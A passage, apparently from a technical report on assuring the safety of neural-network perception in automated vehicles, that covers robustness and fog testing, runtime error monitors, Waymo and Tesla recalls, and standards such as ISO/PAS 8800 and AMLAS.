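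Even a successful robustness proof is weak evidence about the failure rate on the road. Suppose a developer proves that the detector tolerates tiny pixel changes around each of 10,000 test images. A camera frame from another street differs from all the test images by far more than that, so none of the proofs covers it. The proofs do rule out one cause of failure for known images. Burton therefore treats robustness as one of several properties to combine with the measured failure rate.

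### From a haze level to real fog

The BSI example of January 2025 uses a robustness test to support MLR2, which requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in a range of conditions. Because Hawkins expects fog to be especially hard for the car's camera, the team added increasing amounts of artificial haze to its images. It used DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification, to find the level at which the network stopped meeting the requirement. The selected network kept a mean average precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

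The evidence has a gap even without fog. The DeepCert paper that Hawkins cites covers networks that classify images, but the component in the example is a YOLO detector, which must also find the sign. Mean average precision is also an average over many images, so it is a different kind of result from a proof about one image. A reader would need to know which part of the result the team proved and which part it only tested.

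The meaning of 0.5 is a larger problem. If it means that half of each pixel's value comes from the fog colour, as in a common haze model, the sign has lost half its contrast. In the earlier example, where the fog has a density of 0.03 per metre (a visibility of about 100 metres), a sign loses that much contrast at 23 metres. At 80 metres, the distance in SR1, it loses 91%, far beyond the level at which the network still met its requirement.

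A car that brakes at 3 m/s² can stop within 23 metres only if it is travelling below about 12 m/s, or 26 mph. If the detector can't be relied on beyond that distance, the developer could limit the car's speed in such fog or exclude the fog from the ODD. A limit in metres of visibility would work for either purpose, but "haze up to 0.5" would not, because a car cannot measure it without knowing how far away the sign is.

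Simple haze models also leave out drops on the lens and the glow of headlights. The verification team's images of partly hidden signs in fog and low light help, but the haze result applies only to haze. The team could test whether it holds on the road by filming the same signs in real fog at measured distances and visibilities, then comparing the miss rates with those for matching levels of modelled haze.

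Hawkins also wants the network to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. A score of 0.90 alone cannot establish this, so the team would have to show people the same images for a similarly short time and count the signs they miss.

### Neuron coverage and explanations

Other tests measure activity inside the network. Neuron coverage, a proposed substitute for structural coverage, is the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above a chosen level. The idea is that a unit no test has activated might produce untested behaviour.

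Two images can achieve full coverage if one activates 60% of the units and the other activates the remaining 40%. But the network's behaviour depends on which units are active together, and two images test at most two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations of 1,000 units. Coverage also counts activation whether or not the output is right, so a test in which the detector misses the sign can raise coverage as much as one in which it finds it.

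Cheng and colleagues object that many such criteria lack a concrete connection to dependability. A developer who reports 95% coverage cannot say what miss rate it implies, or whether 99% would be safer. To set a threshold, researchers would have to measure coverage in tests of many networks and check whether it predicts their failures on new roads, after controlling for the number and variety of test images. Without such a study, coverage is more useful for choosing tests than for estimating the miss rate. An image that activates units in an unusual way may be worth labelling and checking, whatever the total coverage.

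Explanation methods have a similar limitation. Burton suggests using heat maps to find the causes of failures, but notes that methods of this kind may not directly measure the properties that lead to errors. A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. If the map for a stop sign highlights the right-hand edge of the road instead of the sign, the detector may have learned a shortcut from the German images. Engineers could then test it on signs on the left.

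One suspicious heat map can justify further tests, but many reassuring ones are only weak evidence that the network is reliable. If engineers check 50 randomly chosen maps and all of them highlight the sign, up to about 6% of all maps could still highlight something else, at 95% confidence. The network may also rely on the sign and still misclassify it, for example by labelling a damaged stop sign as a speed limit.

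## Detecting and containing errors during operation

Even a stop-sign detector that meets its requirements misses some signs. The detector in the earlier weighted-average example passed although it missed 0.32% of signs, or about one in 300. Tests also leave out conditions that nobody thought of or that appear only after the car is on sale. Developers therefore add measures that detect errors or limit their harm while the car is running.

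| Measure | Input | Decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Camera frame, or the network's response to it | Accept or reject the frame | The network makes an error on a familiar frame |
| Calibrated confidence | Score of each detection | How cautiously to treat the object | A missed object has no score |
| Plausibility check over time | Detections in successive frames | Keep, correct or drop an object | The same error persists in every frame |
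| Redundancy | Results from several sensors or networks | Which result to act on | All channels fail together |
| ODD monitor | Position, map, weather, visibility | Allow the function or end it | The monitor has no data on the condition that matters |
| Fallback manoeuvre | An alarm | Slow down, stop or hand over to a person | The alarm comes too late, or the manoeuvre is itself dangerous |

### How many alarms are true

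Suppose the network makes an error in one frame out of 1,000. A monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the frames with an error and on 2% of the others. In 10,000 frames:

- 10 frames contain an error, of which the monitor catches 9 and lets 1 pass.
- 9,990 frames contain no error, and the monitor raises a false alarm on about 200 of them.

The monitor reduces undetected errors from one per 1,000 frames to one per 10,000. But only 9 of its 209 alarms, about 4%, are true. At ten frames per second, it raises a false alarm every five seconds on average, so the car cannot brake hard at every alarm. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

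This problem gets worse as the network improves. If the network makes only one error per 10,000 frames, the same monitor still raises about 200 false alarms in those frames, and the share of alarms that are true falls to about 0.45%.

The car could wait for three alarms in a row before reacting. If false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or about one such run every three and a half hours. But false alarms, like misses, tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the developer has to measure runs of them as well as single ones.

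### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs, also called a supervisor, gives each image an anomaly score and rejects the image if the score is too high. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, compared three supervisors. All three calculate the score as 1 minus the highest class probability, but they obtain that probability in different ways:

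- The baseline uses the ordinary softmax output.
- ODIN rescales the raw scores and slightly changes the image, which affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones.
- OpenMax compares the network's response with typical responses to the training images, and adds a probability for an unknown class.

Henriksson and colleagues applied the supervisors to four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and mixed in three kinds of unfamiliar image. Each supervisor's threshold was set strictly enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images. The table shows the share of familiar images rejected at that threshold, for the best and worst of the twelve combinations of classifier and supervisor.

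| Unfamiliar images | Best combination | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs from Tiny ImageNet | 46% | 72% |
| House numbers | 10% | 67% |
| Random noise | 0.5% | 99.8% |

If one frame in 1,000 were unfamiliar, even the 46% in the first row would mean that only about one alarm in 490 was true. ODIN separated noise from photographs almost perfectly with one classifier, but with another it usually gave the noise a lower anomaly score than the familiar photographs. Developers therefore cannot assume that a supervisor that works with one network will work with another. Henriksson and colleagues tuned each supervisor only once, however, and tuning it for each classifier might have helped.

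These experiments are old and used small photographs instead of road scenes, so the percentages do not apply to cars. But Patel and Jung's 2026 lidar study found a similar trade-off in driving data, where thresholds that still met the limit after conditions changed rejected most of the correct detections.

A supervisor also has a more basic limitation, which is that unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs are different sets. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, a network may be right about an image unlike any it has seen, although errors become more likely as such images accumulate. It can also be wrong about a familiar image, for example because a pedestrian is small and partly hidden. The following counts are invented:

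| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frame | 9,870 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar frame | 80 | 20 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar frames would catch 20 of the 50 errors here and raise 80 needless alarms. Henriksson and colleagues argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a safety requirement for a supervisor. Such a requirement would do little for safety unless it also limited how many wrong outputs the supervisor accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. A high score for recognising unfamiliar images doesn't show that a supervisor meets either limit.

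### Calibrated confidence

If confidence scores are calibrated, about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct, and the planner can weigh the consequences of acting on a doubtful detection. If failing to slow down for a real pedestrian is 999 times as bad as slowing down for nobody, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 0.1%. Discarding every detection scored below 0.5 would remove many that justify slowing down.

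A common way to calibrate a trained network is temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant *T* before converting them into probabilities. The developer chooses *T* using labelled images not used in training. In the earlier two-class example, a difference of 2 between the raw scores gives a confidence of 88%. If only 73% of such answers are correct, *T* = 2 reduces the difference to 1 and the confidence to 73%. Scaling corrects the confidences but keeps their order, so a wrong detection that scored higher than a correct one still does.

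Confidence scores can be calibrated on average but misleading in a particular condition. Suppose that detections scored 0.8 are correct 90% of the time by day and 40% at night, and that 80% of them occur by day. The average is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, which matches the score, but the detector is badly overconfident at night. Mahin and colleagues' night-time results showed that detectors also differ in this respect, so a developer has to check calibration separately for each condition and each detector.

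### Checks over time

Objects on the road move in predictable ways. If a car travelling at 15 m/s detects a stop sign 40 metres ahead, the sign should be 38.5 metres ahead a tenth of a second later, and its bounding box should be about 4% wider. If the sign is missing from the next detections, either the network missed it or something is blocking the view. The tracking software can keep the sign in its object list until the car has passed it. A pedestrian whose position jumps by 3 metres in a tenth of a second would be moving at 30 m/s, so at least one of the two positions must be wrong.

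These checks work best on scattered errors. They miss an object that the network never detects, or a shadow that it mistakes for a pedestrian in every frame, because these errors break no rule. How the system responds to an implausible change also matters, as the Tempe crash showed when the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

Deciding how long a car should remember something its sensors can no longer detect is also hard. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis after a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car followed the officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian news report, adds that the car had stopped at the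 officer's signal. A human driver would normally stay put until the officer gave a new signal. But a car that remembers every hidden pedestrian for too long will wait for people who have already left.

### Redundant sensors and networks

A second channel can correct the first if the two rarely fail together. How it affects safety also depends on how the car combines the results. Suppose a camera channel and a radar channel each miss 1% of obstacles and each report a false obstacle in 0.1% of clear frames. If their errors are independent:

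| Rule | Obstacles missed | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Act on one channel alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Act if either channel reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Act only if both channels do | 2% | 0.0001% |

Requiring channels to agree almost eliminates false braking but doubles the misses. Voting among three channels is a compromise, and BMW bases its claim that it needs less test data on this approach.

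Two networks in the same car rarely have independent errors. If they were trained on the same images, electric scooter riders may be missing from both networks' training data, and if the same team labelled the images, both networks learned the same labelling mistakes. They may also share a pretrained backbone. An ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting values, uses disagreement between its members as a sign of uncertainty. But if none of their training images shows a scooter rider, all the members may classify one as a pedestrian with high confidence.

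Even networks trained on separate images tend to fail together, because some frames are hard for both. Suppose 1% of frames show a pedestrian against a low sun, and each network misses 50% of the pedestrians in those frames and 0.1% in the others. Each network's overall miss rate is then about 0.6%. If the misses were independent, both networks would miss the same pedestrian in 0.6% × 0.6% = 0.0036% of frames. But the low-sun frames in which both miss the pedestrian make up 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25% of all frames, which is about 70 times as many. This calculation assumes that the networks' misses are independent within the low-sun frames. If shared training data make them miss the same half, the figure rises to 0.5%.

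Sensors that work on different physical principles are more likely to fail independently. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. The developer still has to look for conditions that affect both, such as wet snow that covers the camera lens and the radar housing.

### Leaving the operational design domain

An ODD monitor can often use information that doesn't depend on the perception network. Satellite positioning and a map give the type of road, a clock gives the time of day, and a weather service can warn of storms. Because these sources don't use the camera, glare that makes the network miss a car doesn't also disable the monitor.

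Waymo used such sources to keep its cars away from floods. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes an empty robotaxi on a road with a 40 mph limit. On 20 April 2026, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The insufficiency was therefore in the car's response rather than its perception. On the same day, Waymo excluded more roads and weather conditions from its approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report.

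Restricting the ODD is quick because the driving software can stay the same. But weather data and maps cannot show every hazard. A burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, and a fog bank may cover only one valley. The car has to measure such conditions itself.

### The fallback manoeuvre

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the car needs a safe response. In a driver-assistance system, the driver takes over. A Level 4 car, which drives itself within restricted areas or conditions, must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails.

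Both responses take time. A car travelling at 31 m/s on a motorway covers 155 metres while a driver takes 5 seconds to react. It then needs another 160 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 m/s². A correct alarm 100 metres before a stationary vehicle would come too late for this response.

Stopping also creates risk. If a car stops needlessly in its lane once per 1,000 km and one such stop in 10,000 causes a rear-end collision, the fallback causes one collision per 10 million km. That alone uses up more than a third of the earlier limit of one per 3.85 million km. The monitor described above would raise a false alarm every 75 metres at 15 m/s, so the developer would have to filter out all but one in 13,000 of them to keep needless stops to one per 1,000 km. Pulling over to the hard shoulder reduces the risk of a rear-end collision, but the car must first check that the shoulder is clear, possibly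 with the network that triggered the alarm.

More false alarms are acceptable when the response is milder, such as slowing down. Slowing from 15 to 7.5 m/s cuts the braking distance at 3 m/s² from 37.5 to 9.4 metres. But slowing down is not always enough, as the flooded road example shows.

Robotaxis can also get advice from a person at a remote office. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of how this failed in Austin, Texas. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding, without hitting anyone. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

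In this case, the second channel was a person, who overruled the car's correct decision. A safer rule would keep the car stationary until the software and the agent both cleared it to go. This rule would cause more blocked traffic when the software misclassified a parked bus as an active one.

### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. It perceives the road with cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and developed a system to detect when poor visibility degraded the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns failures of that detection system.

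NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired visibility, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The warning was therefore missing or late just when the system missed a vehicle. This would be expected if glare affected both vehicle detection and the check on the cameras. The triggering conditions are clearer than the cause inside the software, however, and NHTSA has not established that glare had both effects or found that radar would have prevented the crashes.

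Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not mean it would have prevented them. NHTSA made no finding of a defect, but it upgraded its inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026).

### Collecting data from the fleet

Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety after release, including collecting field data, evaluating risk in the field, taking countermeasures, and retraining, re-validating, re-approving and redeploying AI. It also covers "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument".

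A fleet records far more video than anyone can label, so developers must choose what to keep. A monitor that is too unreliable to brake the car can still help with this choice. In the earlier example, one alarm in 23 pointed to a real error, while only one in 1,000 randomly chosen frames contained one. Labelling only the frames that raised alarms would therefore find about 43 times as many errors per labelled frame. Other useful triggers are hard braking, a driver taking over and an object that only one sensor detects.

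But retraining only on these frames leaves out the errors that the monitor misses. If camera and radar both miss a cyclist and nothing happens, no trigger saves the recording. A random sample of ordinary driving can reveal such errors and is also needed to estimate how often each condition occurs.

Incomplete records make a system look safer than it is. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period it examined.

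The developer can use field data to correct the original risk calculation. In the earlier chain, a triggering condition that occurred once per 1,000 km led to one hazardous event per 5 million km. If the fleet actually encounters the condition once per 100 km, the rate rises to one hazardous event per 500,000 km, although neither the network nor its error rate has changed. The developer must then reduce one of the other factors in the chain or exclude the condition from the ODD.

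### Waymo's school-bus recall

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some of its cars slowed or stopped for such a bus but drove on too early. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo traces the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. Its cars already had a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo therefore attributes the error to an interaction between the changed predictor and an older rule, not to a failure to detect the bus. In its filing, it does not attribute the error to a neural network. A test of the predictor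 alone might have missed the problem, because the new predictions could have been more accurate on average and still have triggered the old rule at the wrong moment.

Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, soon after the broad release in mid-September. The cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. When NHTSA opened its inquiry in October 2025, it estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, which gives roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a million-mile test drive would have had about a 43% chance of producing no citations. Citations also cover only the events that somebody reported.

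Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo completed the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

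The fix may have corrected the original cause even though incidents continued. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the car drove on because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer, which is a different cause of the same hazardous behaviour. A developer can therefore eliminate one cause without reducing the hazard to an acceptable level. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA's new inquiry is meant to find the causes of the later incidents.

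### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's problem with roadworks is closer to a perception failure, but the company's account does not fully explain the cause. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Six occurred in Phoenix in April, when cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Seven occurred in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between cones into closed lanes.

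Waymo attributes the seven California cases to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Training a network on more images of roadworks may help it recognise them, but would not correct a planner that directs the car into a closed lane to avoid another hazard. Waymo changed both parts of the system, made the cars slow down when they detect a possible construction zone, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

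The problem returned in the autumn. TecnoAndroid reported eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving across the United States while it worked on another fix. The count doesn't show how many construction zones the cars passed safely, so the June update may still have reduced the rate of such incidents, though not enough for California to accept the remaining risk.

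### What to argue again after an update

A retrained network is a new component, so test results from before the retraining are no longer direct evidence of how it behaves. Suppose the old version of a stop-sign detector missed 100 signs in a test. The new version finds 60 of those but misses 20 that the old one found. Misses have fallen by 40%, from 100 to 60, but if all 20 new misses are signs outside schools, the car may have become more dangerous. The developer should compare the two versions sign by sign and examine every new miss.

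If Waymo's engineers retrained a network on recordings of particular roadworks, they would need to test it on other roadworks. To show with 95% confidence that the new version fails in fewer than 1% of encounters, they would need 299 independent encounters without a failure.

An update also affects parts of the argument that concern other components:

| Part of the argument | Why the update may invalidate it |
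|---|---|
| Requirements | A new planner may need earlier or more accurate detections |
| Monitor thresholds | The supervisor was tuned to the old network's outputs |
| Redundancy | Two channels may now share training data |
| Vehicle behaviour | An old rule may react badly to new predictions |
| Field evidence | Most of the distance driven belongs to the old version |

Experiments support the second row. Henriksson and colleagues tested their supervisors on versions of each network saved every ten passes through the training data, and found that tuning a supervisor can be delicate when the network's parameters shift. Supervisors generally worked better on more accurate networks, but a developer cannot work out from that tendency where to set the threshold for a new version.

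Restricting the ODD requires a shorter argument because most of the existing evidence still applies. The developer has to show that the car stays within the restricted ODD and that the alternative routes are not more dangerous.

Releasing an update to part of the fleet first limits the harm from a new fault but also delays the fault's discovery. If 5% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week receives the new version, those cars drive 100,000 miles a week. A fault that occurs once per 1.2 million miles, as the citations did in the school-bus case, would take 12 weeks on average to first appear.

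## What the assurance argument must show and how it is challenged

An assurance argument must link every claim to its evidence and assumptions so that a developer can tell which claims an update has invalidated. Good test results alone do not provide these links. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore calls for an explicit argument, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

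Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the context of the argument, the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the result. For the stop-sign detector, the context includes the ODD, the camera and the software that brakes the car. SR1's requirement of 95% of frames is a quantitative target. To use test results as evidence that the detector meets this target, the developer also needs a qualitative argument that the test images resemble British roads, because counting detected signs cannot show that.

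ISO judged detailed requirements impossible, so an assessor working under ISO/PAS 8800 has to judge the argument itself, and two competent assessors may disagree about the same one. Under ISO 26262, by contrast, an assessor can compare a project with the methods that the standard recommends for its ASIL.

Annex B gives an example argument structure, but it is informative (not binding), so a developer may choose a different one. But Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts take even informative documents from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) as a guide to the state of practice. If courts treat ISO documents the same way, a developer who departs from Annex B should be ready to explain why.

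### What UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and AMLAS add

UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case must address, and it requires an independent assessment. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case hold on the road. For example, a car could count how often it passes a stop sign marked on its map without detecting it. If the count is higher than predicted in the safety case, either the claim about the detector is false or the map is out of date. The developer can then find out which before anyone is hurt.

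ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which proposes developing a vehicle and its safety argument together, dates the specification to 2025. Annex B of the specification applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving, which helps a developer fit the safety argument for a neural network into the one for the vehicle.

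AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York, and the 2025 article by Paterson and colleagues is its journal version. It divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for its part of the argument and a list of the evidence needed. This gives a development team more practical direction than a general demand for an argument would.

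*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for focusing on development, having few software tools and not fully explaining how its arguments fit into a system-level safety case. The focus on development is the most serious of these problems for cars that receive updates, because much of the evidence about them arrives after they go on sale.

### The planned ISO 8800 series

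ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. ISO lists both parts of a planned new version as abandoned, and in 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards in their place. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (ISO, 2026) will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (ISO, 2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, which later parts can refine for particular methods, such as machine learning.

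Both projects are at the registration stage, so developers still have to work with the 2024 document. Judging by the plan, any detailed requirements ISO writes for neural networks will come in later parts.

Two technical reports may help sooner. ISO (2026) began one in June on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive use cases. ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), begun the same day, concerns which measurements count as good evidence, a question Clause 8 leaves to each project. But technical reports contain only guidance, so neither will require developers to reach a particular score.

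A United Nations group working on AI under WP.29, the forum that writes international vehicle regulations, discussed a draft dated 28 August 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the draft describes AI risks at each stage of a system's life and draws on ISO/PAS 8800 for ways to manage them. The practices it lists are illustrative. The draft would give manufacturers and authorities a common vocabulary, but it would not require anyone to submit a safety case.

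### Three ways to organise the argument

*Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception in Automotive Applications* (Schwalbe et al., 2020) organises the argument by four known weaknesses of the network: it is a black box, it performs poorly on some inputs, its internal logic may be wrong, and its output may be unstable. Each weakness gets its own requirements and evidence. AMLAS instead organises the argument by stage of development, and Burton by kind of evidence.

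| Structure | Where the evidence on missed signs in heavy rain belongs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| By known weakness | Under poor performance | A weakness that nobody has listed has no branch |
| By stage (AMLAS) | Under requirements, data and verification | A team can complete every stage carefully and still produce a network that fails too often |
| By kind of evidence (Burton) | Under measured failures, causes, monitors or design changes | The link from the separate results to the overall failure rate may be weak |

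The stage structure is the easiest to manage because each team can write the part about its own work. But evidence about one problem ends up in several parts, so an assessor who wants to know whether the detector is safe in heavy rain has to gather it from each of them. The weakness structure keeps that evidence together. Developers can combine the two, for example by using stages for the main branches and checking each branch against a list of weaknesses.

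### Burton's four categories of evidence

Burton distinguishes four categories:

- Direct measurement of the failure rate, for example from tests on approaches to stop signs.
- Evaluation of the network's insufficiencies, such as how its errors are distributed and how well it tolerates small changes to the input.
- Evidence about measures during operation, such as the share of errors that a plausibility check catches.
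- Evidence about measures during design, such as the choice of network and training data.

Direct measurement comes closest to the claim, but as the earlier calculations showed, very low failure rates take too much driving to measure. The other categories have to fill the gap. Burton expresses their combination as a formula, shortened here:

(E₁ ≥ VT₁ and OT₁ ≥ DC₁) and … and (Eₙ ≥ VTₙ and OTₙ ≥ DCₙ) ⇒ 1 − λ ≥ AC

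Each number from 1 to *n* stands for a property of the network, such as robustness. E is the property's measured value and VT is its validation target. OT is the share of related errors that runtime measures detect, and DC is the share they need to detect. λ is the failure rate of the network together with its post-processing, and AC is the acceptance criterion from the safety contract.

The arrow stands for an inductive inference, so the left side makes the right side likely but does not guarantee it. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants developers to make it as small as possible.

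In an invented example, the car is allowed to miss up to 0.5% of stop signs. The detector misses permanent signs on 0.6% of all approaches and temporary signs at roadworks on 0.4%. A stored map makes up for 90% of the misses at permanent signs and 20% of those at temporary ones. This leaves 0.06% + 0.32% = 0.38%, which is within the limit. But if the car also misses signs held up by road workers on 0.15% of approaches, and nobody has tested for these, the true rate is 0.53%, so the conclusion is false even though every condition on the left of the formula is still true.

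The formula also helps a developer decide which errors to reduce by design. Burton notes that software that processes the network's output can often filter out scattered false detections, whereas missed objects are harder to detect. Training the network to miss fewer objects can therefore make sense, even if it produces more false detections and its standard benchmark score falls.

### An argument for the stop-sign detector

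Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, combine earlier structures into one with six main goals. Applied to the stop-sign detector and written as text instead of a GSN diagram, it runs:

- Goal G1: within the ODD, the detector meets its safety requirements.
  - Context: the detector's task, and SR1 to SR3 with their permitted failure rates.
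  - Assumptions: the roads and signs the car will meet, and the quality of the camera images.
  - Assumption: a separate argument covers hardware faults and ordinary software faults.
- Strategy: show that the team has found the functional insufficiencies and their causes, and has reduced them or limited their effects.
  - Goal G2: the requirements on the network are complete and consistent. Solution: the derivation of MLR1 and MLR2, and an independent review.
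  - Goal G3: the data are good enough for training and testing. Solution: the checks on DR1 to DR5.
  - Goal G4: the design can meet the requirements. Solution: a comparison of candidate networks, and tests of the program that rejects bad images.
  - Goal G5: the trained network meets the requirements. Solution: the verification results, including those for fog.
  - Goal G6: measures during operation deal with remaining and new insufficiencies. Solution: records from fleet monitoring, and a procedure for restricting or updating the detector.

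This layout makes it easy to see where an objection applies. A mean average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds signs in 95% of frames, so G2 fails, and even perfect results under G5 would not change that. Under G3, no measurements support the claim that the German and British cameras are comparable. In GSN, a diamond marks a goal that still needs support, so the assessor can see that the team knows about the gap.

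Burton and Herd divide the six goals into subgoals. One subgoal of G4 is that the network performs as well in the car as it did during development. This needs its own evidence because engineers often remove parts of a network, or store its parameters less precisely, to fit it on the car's computer. If the team ran its verification tests on the original network, it tested a slightly different network from the one it sells.

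A subgoal of G6 is that an update does not improve one property while making another unacceptably worse. The comparison of old and new misses described earlier would be evidence for this subgoal.

### Doubts about each link

The diagram of an assurance argument can be complete even if some of its steps are poorly supported. Burton and Herd use a method by Hawkins and colleagues that adds a separate confidence argument wherever the main argument assumes something. The developer has to justify the context, the evidence and the inference from evidence to claim. Each justification should give reasons for confidence, identify the remaining doubts and explain why they are acceptable.

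Burton and Herd apply the method to a detector of unfamiliar inputs. The context is the assumption that such inputs occur on the road and affect safety. The evidence is a set of tests in which the detector recognises them, and the inference is that rejecting them makes the car fail less often. In the earlier example with invented counts, a perfect detector of unfamiliar frames caught only 20 of 50 errors. Even with flawless evidence, the inference would justify only a small part of the safety claim.

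They also sort doubts into four levels, adapted from the economist Sheila Dow. The stop-sign examples are invented.

| Level | Source of doubt | Example | Would more tests of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world itself | A gust blows a branch in front of a sign | No, but they can measure how often it happens |
| 2 | Too few observations | The team has tested only 200 approaches | Yes |
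| 3 | Incomplete or irrelevant evidence | All the test images come from Germany | No |
| 4 | Too little knowledge of what matters | Nobody suspects that the height of the sun affects the detector | Rarely |

High confidence in an argument is justified only if the doubts at all four levels are mild. Statistical confidence levels cover only the first two, so a report of "99% confidence" may not address the most serious doubts.

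For a pedestrian detector, the most serious doubt is about what counts as a pedestrian. Burton and Herd suggest requiring the car to detect every obstacle instead, human or not. This removes much of the ambiguity, and might have avoided some of the problems caused by the system's changing labels in the Tempe crash. But if the detector reports a person at the kerb only as an obstacle, the planner has less basis for predicting that they will step into the road.

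### How 99.5% can fall short of 98%

Herd and Burton, in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024), object to judging safety by single figures such as accuracy or recall. They use subjective logic, a form of probability theory that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. An opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. After *r* passed tests and *s* failed ones, a common rule gives:

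b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no tests, the uncertainty *u* is 1. The expected pass rate is *b* + *a* × *u*, where *a* is the base rate, the pass rate one would assume without evidence. The base rate is often set to 0.5.

In an example from the same researchers, a network with a target of 98% passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. Correcting for label errors and for doubts about whether the tests are representative lowers the estimate to 98.76%. The estimate is still above the target, but the lower confidence bound is now below 98%, so the evidence no longer shows that the network meets the target.

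Two invented levels of trust reproduce the corrected estimate. Suppose the developer trusts the labels to a degree of 0.995 and the choice of tests to a degree of 0.99, which multiply to 0.985. Subjective logic multiplies belief and disbelief by this number and moves the rest to uncertainty:

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected pass rate | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
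| Tests taken at face value | 0.99495 | 0.00500 | 0.00005 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| After the discount | 0.98008 | 0.00492 | 0.01500 | 98.76% | 96.9% |

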